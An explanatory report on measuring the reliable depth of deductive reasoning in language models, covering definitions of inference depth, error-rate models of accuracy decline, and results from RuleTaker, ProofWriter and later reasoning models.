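# How the reliable depth of deductive reasoning has grown across language model generations

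## What is inference depth, and which models are being compared?

Inference depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of deductions from the given facts to a conclusion, where each step depends on the one before it. Researchers use it to grade the difficulty of reasoning problems for language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that can manage two steps may fail at ten, even when each step is easy. The standard tests of 2020 and 2021 stopped at five steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested models on up to 22.

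This report examines how the depth that models can reach at a fixed accuracy has grown. It may have risen smoothly from one model to the next, jumped when developers changed their training methods, or risen quickly on some kinds of problem and hardly at all on others. *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models* (2023) studied an early version of this question, how deductive ability changes as models get larger and problems need more steps. Comparing models is difficult because the tests changed along with the models and papers count steps in different ways.

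Unless noted otherwise, all results are for models working without code or other tools. Most of these problems are trivial with the right tool. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked their answers with an ordinary interpreter for Prolog, a logic programming language, and it took half a second on the largest problems.

### Deduction, and an example of depth 3

In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that deduction can still produce new knowledge, even though in a narrow technical sense the conclusion adds nothing to the premises. They give the example of Fermat's last theorem, which already followed from the axioms of mathematics, although nobody knew it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it. Depth is one measure of the work needed to get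 from premises to conclusion.

Take an invented problem with two facts and five rules.

- Fact: Tessa is a baker.
- Fact: Tessa owns a bicycle.
- Rule 1: Bakers get up early.
- Rule 2: People who own a bicycle are fit.
- Rule 3: People who get up early and are fit are cheerful.
- Rule 4: Cheerful people are popular.
- Rule 5: Bakers own an oven.

The question is whether Tessa is popular. Rule 1 shows that Tessa gets up early, and rule 2 shows that she is fit. Rule 3 combines those two results to show that she is cheerful, and rule 4 then shows that she is popular. The proof length is 4 because the proof has four steps. The depth is only 3 because rules 1 and 2 do not depend on each other, so the longest chain has three steps: one of those two rules, then rule 3, then rule 4. Rule 5 also applies to Tessa, but its conclusion about the oven does not help show that she is popular.

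For the same text, the question of whether Tessa is cheerful has depth 2, and whether she is fit has depth 1. Whether she is a baker has depth 0, because the answer is already among the facts.

In real tests, a conclusion may have more than one proof. If the list also contained the rule "bakers are popular", Tessa's popularity would follow in a single step, and the length of the longer proof would be a poor measure of the reasoning a model had to do. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, therefore use the depth of the shallowest proof. Al-Negheimish and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only one rule for each kind of conclusion.

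The other complication arises when the answer to a question is no. Suppose the bicycle belongs to Tom. Tessa's popularity then has no proof, but a model still has to trace the chain back from "popular" through "cheerful" and "fit" to find the gap. Al-Negheimish and colleagues make their unprovable problems this way, by altering one fact. Tests also differ in which answer they count as correct when there is no proof. Clark and colleagues treat an unproved statement as false, while *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a third answer, "uncertain". The number of possible answers changes how often a model would be right by guessing.

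### Depth, size, length and branching

Problem size is the number of facts and rules, which is seven in the example. Adding fifty facts about Tessa's neighbours would raise it to 57, but the question would still have depth 3. Context length is the amount of text given to the model, measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Rewriting rule 4 as a paragraph of legal prose would increase the context length without changing the problem size or depth.

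Branches are side chains that meet in a proof, as early rising and fitness meet in rule 3. If rule 3 also required a good night's sleep, and one extra fact and rule supplied it, the proof length would rise to 5 but the depth would not change. Some branches are dead ends. If the list included "accordion players are popular", a model working backwards from the question would have one more route to rule out. Depth grows only when the chain gets longer. If we added the rule "popular people get invited to weddings" and asked whether Tessa gets invited to weddings, the depth would rise to 4.

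In practice these quantities tend to rise together. Al-Negheimish and colleagues built their problems so that the proof needs every rule and fact, so deeper problems are also longer. The median length rises from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. Their first statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the decline in accuracy to context length, but depth and length were so closely correlated (0.97) that the analysis could not reliably separate their effects.

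A second experiment used 50 new sets of facts and rules, each ten steps deep, with questions of depth 0 to 10 about each set. The median text had about 2,600 tokens. Four models with downloadable weights averaged 85.5% at depth 0 and 68.3% at depth 10, on questions where guessing gets 50%. Since the text was the same at every depth, the extra steps must account for that drop. Accuracy was also lower on longer text. At depth 4, these models averaged 97.8% on the original problems, which were about 350 tokens long, and 77.3% on the new ones. When a test increases depth and length together, part of what looks like a limit on reasoning may be a limit on finding the right line in a long text.

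Depth and proof length are also easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues grade their problems by "proof size", the total number of steps. Of their 1,000 problems with seven steps, only 21 contain a chain of seven, and the longest chain averages 4.67 steps. Accuracy generally fell as either number rose. When they held one fixed and varied the other, almost none of the differences was statistically significant, so their data cannot show which of the two lowers accuracy. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (Gaskell, Miao and colleagues, 2022) uses "proof length" to mean the number of sentences from the text that a proof uses. By that count, Tessa's proof has length 6. The same problem can therefore be reported as "six-step" in one paper and "three-step" in another.

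### Five families of tasks

Tessa's problem is a rule-chaining problem. The model gets facts and rules, in English or a formal language, and has to decide whether a statement follows from them.

Logic grids are puzzles like "who owns the zebra?" Several neighbours each have a house, a pet and a drink, and clues such as "the tea drinker lives next to the cat owner" leave only one possible arrangement. Depth is harder to measure in these puzzles because a solver may try an entry and later undo it, so researchers often grade them by the number of possible arrangements before the clues are applied.

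In move puzzles, the model has to list a sequence of legal moves that reaches a goal. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. Arkoudas and Batzoglou left such puzzles out of their test, arguing that the solution follows a fixed recursive pattern, so a long one tests bookkeeping more than reasoning. That is a good reason not to treat 1,023 moves as equivalent to 1,023 steps of rule chaining.

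In a graph search task, the model receives a list of connections between points and must find a route to a goal, or only the right first move. The relevant measure is lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search (checking everything one link away, then everything two links away, and so on) needed to tell which first move leads to the goal. If two paths from the starting point both continue for six links before one reaches a dead end, a model cannot choose well by looking only at the first link.

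State tracking means keeping a record up to date through a series of operations. In an early example, which Clark and colleagues quote from a 2016 dataset, Mary goes to the hallway, John goes to the office, and the question is where Mary is. Harder versions use variables. For example, *x* starts at 2, *y* becomes *x* plus 3, *x* and *y* swap values, and so on for dozens of lines. An operation on a variable that doesn't affect the answer adds length but not depth.

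### Five generations of models

| Generation | Years | Typical models | What happens before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers fine-tuned on logic data | 2020–2021 | RoBERTa | Nothing written |
| Models prompted with examples | 2020–2022 | GPT-3 | Usually nothing written |
| Standard models prompted for chain of thought | 2022–2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 | Steps, because the prompt asks for them |
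| First reasoning models | 2024–2025 | o1, DeepSeek-R1 | Long reasoning, as a result of training |
| Models of 2026 | 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon | Long reasoning, often with an adjustable budget |

The years overlap because older methods stayed in use. All of these models are based on the transformer, a neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and all begin with pretraining. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to better predict missing or upcoming tokens. Any deductive skill from this stage is a by-product of learning to predict tokens.

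Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on examples of a particular task. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained model from 2019, on tens of thousands of computer-generated problems much like Tessa's. Given the facts, the rules and a statement, the model output one number, and a number above zero meant "true".

With GPT-3, researchers could put a few solved examples into the prompt instead of giving the model extra training. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It also made deduction tests a better guide to general ability, since the model had no extra training on thousands of near-identical problems.

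A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. In Tessa's case, it might be the four steps of the proof, written as sentences. The model draws on the sentences it has already written to produce the next one, so it can use a result from the first step in the third. Researchers first got models to do this through prompting alone, with either worked examples or a plain instruction. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison traces the "think step by step" instruction to a May 2022 paper. A model such as GPT-4o is a standard model even when the prompt asks for steps, because reasoning models are defined by their training.

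That training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The model produces several answers to a problem, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With checkable rewards, a simple program assigns the score instead of a human judge. For maths problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a rule-based grader that extracts the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the correct one.

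The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its pretrained DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards only for correct answers and proper format and no human-written reasoning to copy. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning. However, a reward for the final answer doesn't check the steps, so a model can receive it after a faulty argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou make the same complaint about most reasoning tests, which also grade only the answers.

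The first widely available reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, against 12% for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking on each problem. Thinking tokens are the units of text in a reasoning model's chain of thought, and a thinking budget is the limit or effort setting that controls how many it may use. Al-Negheimish and colleagues, for example, set the effort to "high" where they could and capped most models at 64,000 tokens of output. They acknowledge that a larger cap might have raised accuracy on the deepest problems. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o1's reasoning, which limits what outsiders can learn about where a chain went wrong.

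New models came out quickly in 2026, and studies of reasoning depth lag behind them. The strongest models in the study Al-Negheimish and colleagues published in October were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), and OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), and Willison covered OpenAI's next release a week later (*GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, 2026).

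The developers' own figures do not show how many deductive steps the newest models can reliably perform. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page covers coding, computer use, office work, scientific research and broad expert questions, none of which are tested with a set number of deductive steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. That score makes it likely that the newest models can reason deeper than GPT-5.5, but it cannot be converted into a number of steps and does not show which part of the training made the difference.

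## How is maximum reliable depth measured?

Maximum reliable depth is the greatest depth at which a model's accuracy on one task family stays at or above a chosen threshold, such as 50% or 90%. The claim that a model can reason 20 steps deep is therefore incomplete without the kind of problem and the success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses almost the same measure, called "horizon length". Horizon length is the first step at which accuracy drops below the threshold, so it is one step past the maximum reliable depth. With a 50% threshold, either measure can be called the "50% horizon" for short.

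Measured accuracy can dip below the threshold and recover at greater depths, so only depths before the first dip count. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet tracked seven variables through a list of operations. It was right on 85% of problems with 15 operations, 68% with 20 and 80% with 25. At a threshold of 75%, its maximum reliable depth is 15, even though it passed again at 25. The rebound is probably noise, since each figure is based on only 40 problems. The test skipped depths 16 to 19, so the true value could be as high as 19.

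### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets 50% on a yes/no test. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

After correcting for guessing, a model that only guesses scores 0 and one that answers everything correctly scores 1. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, got 67% at depth 20 on their yes/no problems. Its corrected score is (0.67 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.34. A model could get that result by solving about a third of the problems and guessing on the rest. The same 67% would correct to about 0.50 on a test with three possible answers, and would need almost no correction on a task that requires the model to write out a long list of moves.

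With 200 problems at each depth, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's accuracy is roughly 60% to 73%, or 20% to 46% after correcting for guessing. The model was clearly doing better than chance, but this is weak evidence that it can reliably follow a chain of 20 steps.

The correction assumes that a model guesses when it is stuck, but most of the models in this study leaned towards answering "unprovable" as problems got deeper. The correction still works here because half the problems were unprovable, so a model that always gave that answer would score 50%, the same as guessing. On an unbalanced test, the chance level should be the share of the more common answer. No formula can remove right answers reached for the wrong reasons. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 problems unprovable, but it identified the missing fact in its reasoning summaries for only 34 of them.

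The threshold must also be corrected for guessing. A raw threshold of 50% is useless on a yes/no test because guessing meets it at any depth. On such a test, a corrected 50% corresponds to a raw 75%, and a corrected 90% to a raw 95%.

### If every step carries the same risk

The simplest model of how accuracy falls with depth has one number, *p*, the probability that the next step is right when all earlier steps are right. Two steps in a row succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *N* steps with probability *p*ᴺ. To find the depth at which accuracy reaches a threshold *s*, set *p*ᴺ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. That gives *N* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so:

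*N* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

Sinha and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that *p* is the same at every step and that the model never repairs a mistake. On a yes/no test, *p*ᴺ describes the score after correcting for guessing, because a model that makes a mistake can still guess the right answer.

Chapra and colleagues fitted *p* separately for each model and task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *p* was 0.987 on the variable-tracking task and 0.863 on a task about shifting alliances and rivalries among ten agents. The table shows what those values imply, with two higher ones for comparison.

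| Per-step accuracy | 50% horizon (steps) | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.3% | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 98.7% | 53 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 69 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |

A horizon below one step means that the model misses the 90% threshold even on one-step problems. With *p* = 0.863, it gets 86.3% of them right.

Small gains in per-step accuracy lengthen the 50% horizon much more when accuracy is already high. Going from 80% to 90% raises the horizon from 3.1 steps to 6.6, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600 steps. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests made of short questions can make progress falsely appear to be slowing. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on single steps looks nearly unchanged on such a test, although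 it can handle chains ten times as long.

The same sensitivity makes estimates of the horizon imprecise. The 0.987 figure has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 0.985 to 0.989, but the corresponding 50% horizons range from 46 to 63 steps.

The 4.7-step figure is even less reliable. The shortest problems in the test had five steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 35% of those right, where the formula predicts 48%. The fitted *p* is too high for short problems because the model also solved a few very long ones, including two of 40 at 50 steps, where the formula predicts fewer than one success in a thousand. If *p* were fitted only to the five-step problems, it would be 0.81, and the 50% horizon would be 3.3 steps. Chapra and colleagues found that 56% of the model's correct answers on this task followed faulty reasoning, so some of its successes on long problems were probably luck.

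They also warn that the formula is too optimistic in general, because one mistake makes later mistakes more likely. I don't think this makes the formula too optimistic if success means a run without errors.

Such a run fails at its first mistake, and *p* applies only to steps whose earlier steps were all correct, so what happens after a mistake doesn't matter. The formula doesn't hold when the error rate changes before the first mistake.

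### Does the risk stay the same?

Some evidence on reliable depth comes from AI agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length, measured by how long the task takes a human. An agent's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then work like a radioactive half-life. By February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord had dropped this view after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that every model's failure rate seemed to fall as tasks went on.

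However, the average error rate per step can fall even if the model's error rate on each problem stays constant. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error per step on half of its problems and a 1% chance on the other half. Averaged over all problems, its error rate is 4.6% per step for the first ten steps and 1.8% per step from there to step 50. The average falls because most of the hard problems have failed by step ten, so most of those left are easy.

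Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If tasks differ in difficulty, the same success curve can come from error rates that are constant, rising or (for some curves) falling. Telling them apart requires repeated runs of each task, or the same task at several lengths. This is easier with depth tests, because a program can generate the same kind of problem at any length. Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this type and found that per-step accuracy fell as the task went on.

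Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, build a rising error rate into the formula. They assume that the chance of error at step *d* is *ε* + *gd*, where *ε* is a baseline and *g* is the increase per step. Adding up the risks over *N* steps gives about *εN* + *gN*²/2, and the probability of a run without errors is then at most:

exp(−*εN* − *gN*²/2)

When *g* = 0, this is the constant-error curve. On puzzles that involve reordering a list by swapping neighbours, GPT-4o has an estimated *ε* of 0.02 and *g* of 0.001, so its risk of an error is 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. Its 50% horizon is 22.3 steps, compared with about 35 if the risk had stayed at 2%. Its 90% horizon is 4.7 steps, and its 95% horizon is 2.4.

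The rising rate fits their data better than a constant one, explaining 89% of the variance instead of 71%. But the extra term is modest over the relevant depths, and they describe the decline as "only mildly super-exponential". Their deeper puzzles also used longer lists, so some of the apparent rise may come from having more to track at each step. They attribute the rise to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant earlier tokens, becoming more diffuse as the text gets longer. But the increase in diffuseness they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase that the formula requires.

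### A curve with a plateau

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from a different picture, in which small internal errors do no harm until they add up to more than the model can absorb. They make four assumptions:

- On a given task, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters are slightly off from those of one that never errs.
- It outputs a wrong token when its internal error exceeds a fixed size.
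- The largest internal error in a run has *q* independent components, each following a bell curve centred on zero.
- The typical size of those components grows in proportion to *c*, the length of the task.

Accuracy is then the probability that the largest error stays below the limit. The sum of *q* squared bell-curve variables follows a standard distribution, chi-squared, which leads to:

accuracy = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2)

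Here γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ is the gamma function. The parameter *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is roughly the number of ways in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). With *r* = 0.0001, this gives 98% accuracy at length *c* = 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Accuracy stays near 100% at first, then falls quickly, then more slowly. In this slow tail, doubling the length divides accuracy by about 2 to the power *q*.

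Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with thinking switched on, using about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of linear formulas, choosing the non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm supplied, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition and multiplication. The formula fitted most of the results well, and they report that one that assumes errors are independent did not.

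The formula failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model was switching methods depending on the length of the numbers, which would violate the first assumption. When they prescribed a method, the curve fitted again. This supports their explanation, but it also means the formula can fail whenever a model is free to choose its approach.

The fourth assumption is also less secure than the good fits suggest. If errors in different parts of the text were unrelated, their typical size would grow with the square root of the length, and a curve based on square-root growth fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer proportional growth because it gives values of *q* that are easier to interpret. All eight tasks are also repetitive procedures in which each step depends on only a few tokens, so the fits don't show that the curve carries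 over to problems where the model must work out which rule to use.

### Gradual decline or cliff?

In the next table, all three curves are set to cross 50% at about 22 steps, the value given above for GPT-4o. The plateau curve uses *q* = 2.

| Curve | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps | 90% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 86% | 73% | 54% | 29% | 8% | 3.4 |
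| Rising error | 89% | 78% | 55% | 20% | 1% | 4.7 |
| Plateau | over 99% | 97% | 58% | 19% | 5% | 12.2 |

A constant error rate makes accuracy decline gradually, with no point at which reasoning suddenly fails. A rising error rate makes accuracy fall faster, but at these values the difference is small. The plateau curve comes closest to a sudden drop, and larger values of *q* make it steeper. A sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has stopped reasoning, since accumulated noise can also cause one.

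*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most tokens are easy and that errors concentrate in the roughly 9% that depend on distant context or outside knowledge. If those key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer, accuracy falls more slowly than the constant-error formula predicts. This is a good reason not to count tokens as steps, but the argument applies less to deductive depth, because each additional step presumably adds at least one key token.

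Under the constant-error formula, the 50% horizon is always 6.6 times the 90% horizon, so the ranking of models is the same at any threshold. Under the plateau curve, the ranking can depend on the threshold. On the chain of linear formulas, Raju and Netrapalli's fitted values give 50% horizons of about 104 steps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 196 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but 90% horizons of about 83 and 81.

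Agent tasks also show a large gap between thresholds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluator METR, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A constant error rate would make them 3.1 times shorter. Both horizons doubled about every seven months, so the choice of threshold in that study affected the length of the horizon but not its growth rate. METR did not have enough data to measure a 95% horizon confidently. Extrapolating to such high thresholds is risky because, as Ord notes, two curves that fit the agent data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

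### What to hold fixed between generations

A difference between an old model and a new one says something about depth only if the conditions of the test were the same. These are the main ones:

- Prompt. Raju and Netrapalli found that a prompt which had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place value raised its multiplication accuracy above that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. A change of wording can outweigh a better model.
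- Answer format. This sets the chance level. It also matters how graders treat answers that they cannot read. Chapra and colleagues leave them out of their estimates of *p*, while other tests may count them as wrong.
- Context length, which affects accuracy separately from depth. The amount of information in each step, such as the length of the list in a swapping puzzle, needs the same care.
- Number of distractors, meaning facts and rules that the proof does not need. The main problems of Al-Negheimish and colleagues have none, so their results are not comparable with those of a test that hides ten useful rules among a hundred.
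- Thinking budget. In the same study, the Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10. Guo and colleagues ran their reasoning models at medium effort and treat the resulting horizons as lower bounds.
- Tool access. With an exact solver, the models that Guo and colleagues tested got 76–94% on the deeper swapping puzzles, against 17–42% without it.
- Sample size. A model tested on few problems can appear to pass or fail a threshold by luck.

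Test conditions cannot be fully matched across the whole period. RoBERTa needed fine-tuning and wrote no reasoning, so no single prompt or thinking budget could suit both it and GPT-5.5. Even among recent models, an identical prompt may suit one better than another. The most informative comparisons change one condition at a time and report accuracy at every depth, so readers can apply their own threshold for reliability.

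### What 40 trials can show

Chapra and colleagues ran 40 trials for each model at each depth. If a model gets 20 of 40 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 34% to 66%. If those problems were ten steps deep, the 50% horizon under the constant-error formula could be anywhere from 6.4 to 16.8 steps. A newer model could have twice the reliable depth of an older one, and results at ten steps alone might not be enough to confirm it.

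High accuracy thresholds are harder to confirm. A score of 36 out of 40 is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 97%. Even a score of 40 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy of 91%. A tester would need about 370 trials without an error to show with the same confidence that a model is at least 99% accurate at some depth.

Forty trials are also too few to distinguish the constant and rising error curves in the table above. The two curves differ by five percentage points at ten steps, and narrowing the interval to plus or minus five points would take nearly 300 trials. Forty trials would be enough to distinguish the plateau curve at that depth, since it predicts 97%.

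Fitting one curve to all depths pools the data, which let Chapra and colleagues get a narrow interval for *p* from 400 trials per task. The interval is reliable only if the curve has the right shape. On the alliance task, where the curve fits poorly, their interval for *p* is 0.836 to 0.882, but the results on five-step problems alone imply a value of 0.81.

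## How deep did models chain rules before reasoning models?

From 2020 to 2024, the main tests of rule chaining stopped at five or six steps. Models fine-tuned on such problems got nearly all of them right, even at the deepest level. Models that were only prompted did much worse, sometimes even on one-step problems. None of these models had the training that defines a reasoning model, so their scores are a historical baseline and don't show what 2026 models can do.

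### RuleTaker

The best-known fine-tuned models of this period are the RuleTakers of Clark and colleagues, and the name also came to stand for their dataset. A program builds each problem in five stages:

1. It draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, using a handful of names, attributes and relations.
2. It applies the rules repeatedly until no new conclusions appear, and records the depth of each conclusion.
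3. If no conclusion is as deep as the dataset requires, it discards the problem and starts again.
4. It picks provable statements at each depth and makes false questions by negating provable statements. It also adds questions about statements that have no proof.
5. It turns everything into English with simple templates.

In one of these problems, the rabbit eats the bald eagle. Under the rules, an animal is furry if it eats the eagle but not the rabbit, and every furry animal likes the cat. No fact or rule implies that the rabbit eats itself, so the program treats that as false. The rabbit is therefore furry, and it follows, at depth 2, that the rabbit likes the cat.

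Clark and colleagues generated five datasets of 100,000 questions each, whose deepest questions required 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 reasoning steps respectively. They trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each dataset and tested every copy on unseen problems up to depth 5.

| Deepest training questions | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 57.9% | 34.3% | 20.4% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
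| 1 | 100% | 99.0% | 36.8% | 23.1% | 11.4% | 12.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 71.1% | 43.4% | 37.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

The copy trained up to depth 3 did almost as well on four- and five-step questions, which were not in its training data. The paper's headline result of 95% or more on chains deeper than those in training comes from this copy and holds only for it, since the copy trained up to depth 2 got only 37.2% at depth 5. Each depth has at least 2,000 test questions, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

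The copy trained only on depth 0 scored 11.2% at depth 5, far below the 50% expected from guessing on true/false questions. It had learned to treat every statement as false unless the text contained it, and most of the deepest questions concern provable statements. Judging by that score, treating every statement as provable would get nearly 90% at depth 5 without any chaining. This makes 97.6% at depth 5 less impressive than it looks, but it can't account for high scores on the whole test, because the same approach would fail on the many unprovable statements at shallower depths.

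### Proofs as well as answers

In *PROVER*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa model on the same data to produce a proof with each answer. Their system, PRover, has separate components for giving the answer, selecting the facts and rules in the proof, and predicting the links between them. A proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches a valid one.

By that standard, PRover got 87% of proofs right overall and 65% at depth 5, where 99% of its answers were right. At a 90% threshold, its maximum reliable depth is at least 5 for answers but only 1 for proofs, because proof accuracy is 93.2% at depth 1 and 84.8% at depth 2. Exact matching is a harsh standard, though, since PRover predicted six of the seven links in a depth-5 proof correctly on average. PRover also produces the answer with a separate component that doesn't use the proof, so the proof, right or wrong, doesn't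 show whether the model guessed the answer or followed those steps to reach it.

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) builds the proof as part of the reasoning. It uses the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a pretrained model that outputs text. This version has about 30 times as many parameters as PRover. In its step-by-step method, the model reads the facts and rules and writes one conclusion that follows from a single rule. An ordinary program adds this conclusion to the text and runs the model again. When the model produces no new conclusions, the program looks for the statement in question among the existing ones and assembles its proof from the recorded steps.

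For comparison, another copy of T5 wrote the answer and the whole proof at once. The table shows results for models trained on problems up to depth 3, on the version of the test in which unproved statements count as false.

| Depth | Answers, all at once | Answers, step by step | Proofs, all at once | Proofs, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 91.7% |
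| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

Writing the proof all at once worked slightly better than writing it step by step at the depths in the training data, but much worse beyond them. At a 90% threshold, both methods have a maximum reliable depth of 3 for proofs. At 50%, it is 4 for the all-at-once method and at least 5 for the step-by-step method.

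The step-by-step model solves only a depth-1 problem on each call, and the surrounding program reaches greater depths by calling it repeatedly. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is wasteful, because it derives everything that follows from the facts, whether or not it is relevant to the question. Each new conclusion also takes up some of the model's input, which by default held only 512 tokens. Even so, the experiment showed that a model reliable at single steps can reason to greater depths than it was trained on if it can reuse its earlier conclusions. Chain of thought relies on the same idea, without the external program.

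*RULEBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to uncertain rules, such as one that says, with 70% confidence, that people with a child in common are married. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. The model trained on chains of up to five rules scored 0.97 at depth 0, 0.89 at depth 1, 0.63 at depth 4 and 0.74 at depth 5.

The rise at the end probably doesn't mean longer chains were easier. Chaining uncertain rules can make a conclusion so improbable that the correct label becomes "false". A model with no training on chains labels such conclusions false anyway, because it treats them as unsupported, and its score rose from 0.26 at depth 1 to 0.55 at depth 5.

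### Deduction or statistics?

High scores on new problems from the same generator may only show that a model has learned patterns in how the generator builds problems. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, on simple if-then problems up to depth 6. They generated the problems in two ways. The rules-first method draws facts and rules at random and then works out what follows. The labels-first method randomly picks which statements will be true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem in the set, but each produces some kinds more often than others.

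The model trained on rules-first problems got 95.5% at depth 6 on new problems of the same kind, but 57.3% on labels-first problems. The model trained on labels-first problems transferred worse. It got 99.0% at depth 6 on its own kind, but on rules-first problems it got 66.9% at depth 1 and 53.0% at depth 2. Training on both kinds produced high scores again, but when the researchers adjusted the labels-first method to allow more alternative proofs, accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.6% to 55.2%.

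Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that each layer performed one round of deduction, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. BERT therefore had enough capacity to solve these problems, but training did not produce parameters that solved them all.

They argue that the trained models relied on statistical clues, such as the number of rules. In these problems, an extra rule can never invalidate a proof, so statements are more likely to be provable when there are more rules. The answer was "true" for 93% of rules-first problems with 80 rules. When the researchers rebalanced the training data to remove most of this clue, accuracy on labels-first problems at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Removing every clue is impractical because there are too many and they can combine. Balancing the data for one combination of three clues would have required generating at least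 56 times as many problems.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That fits the labels-first model, which failed on single steps, better than the rules-first model, which still got 96.0% on labels-first problems at depth 3. The rules-first model's accuracy fell on longer chains, so at a 95% threshold, changing the generator reduced its maximum reliable depth from 6 to 3.

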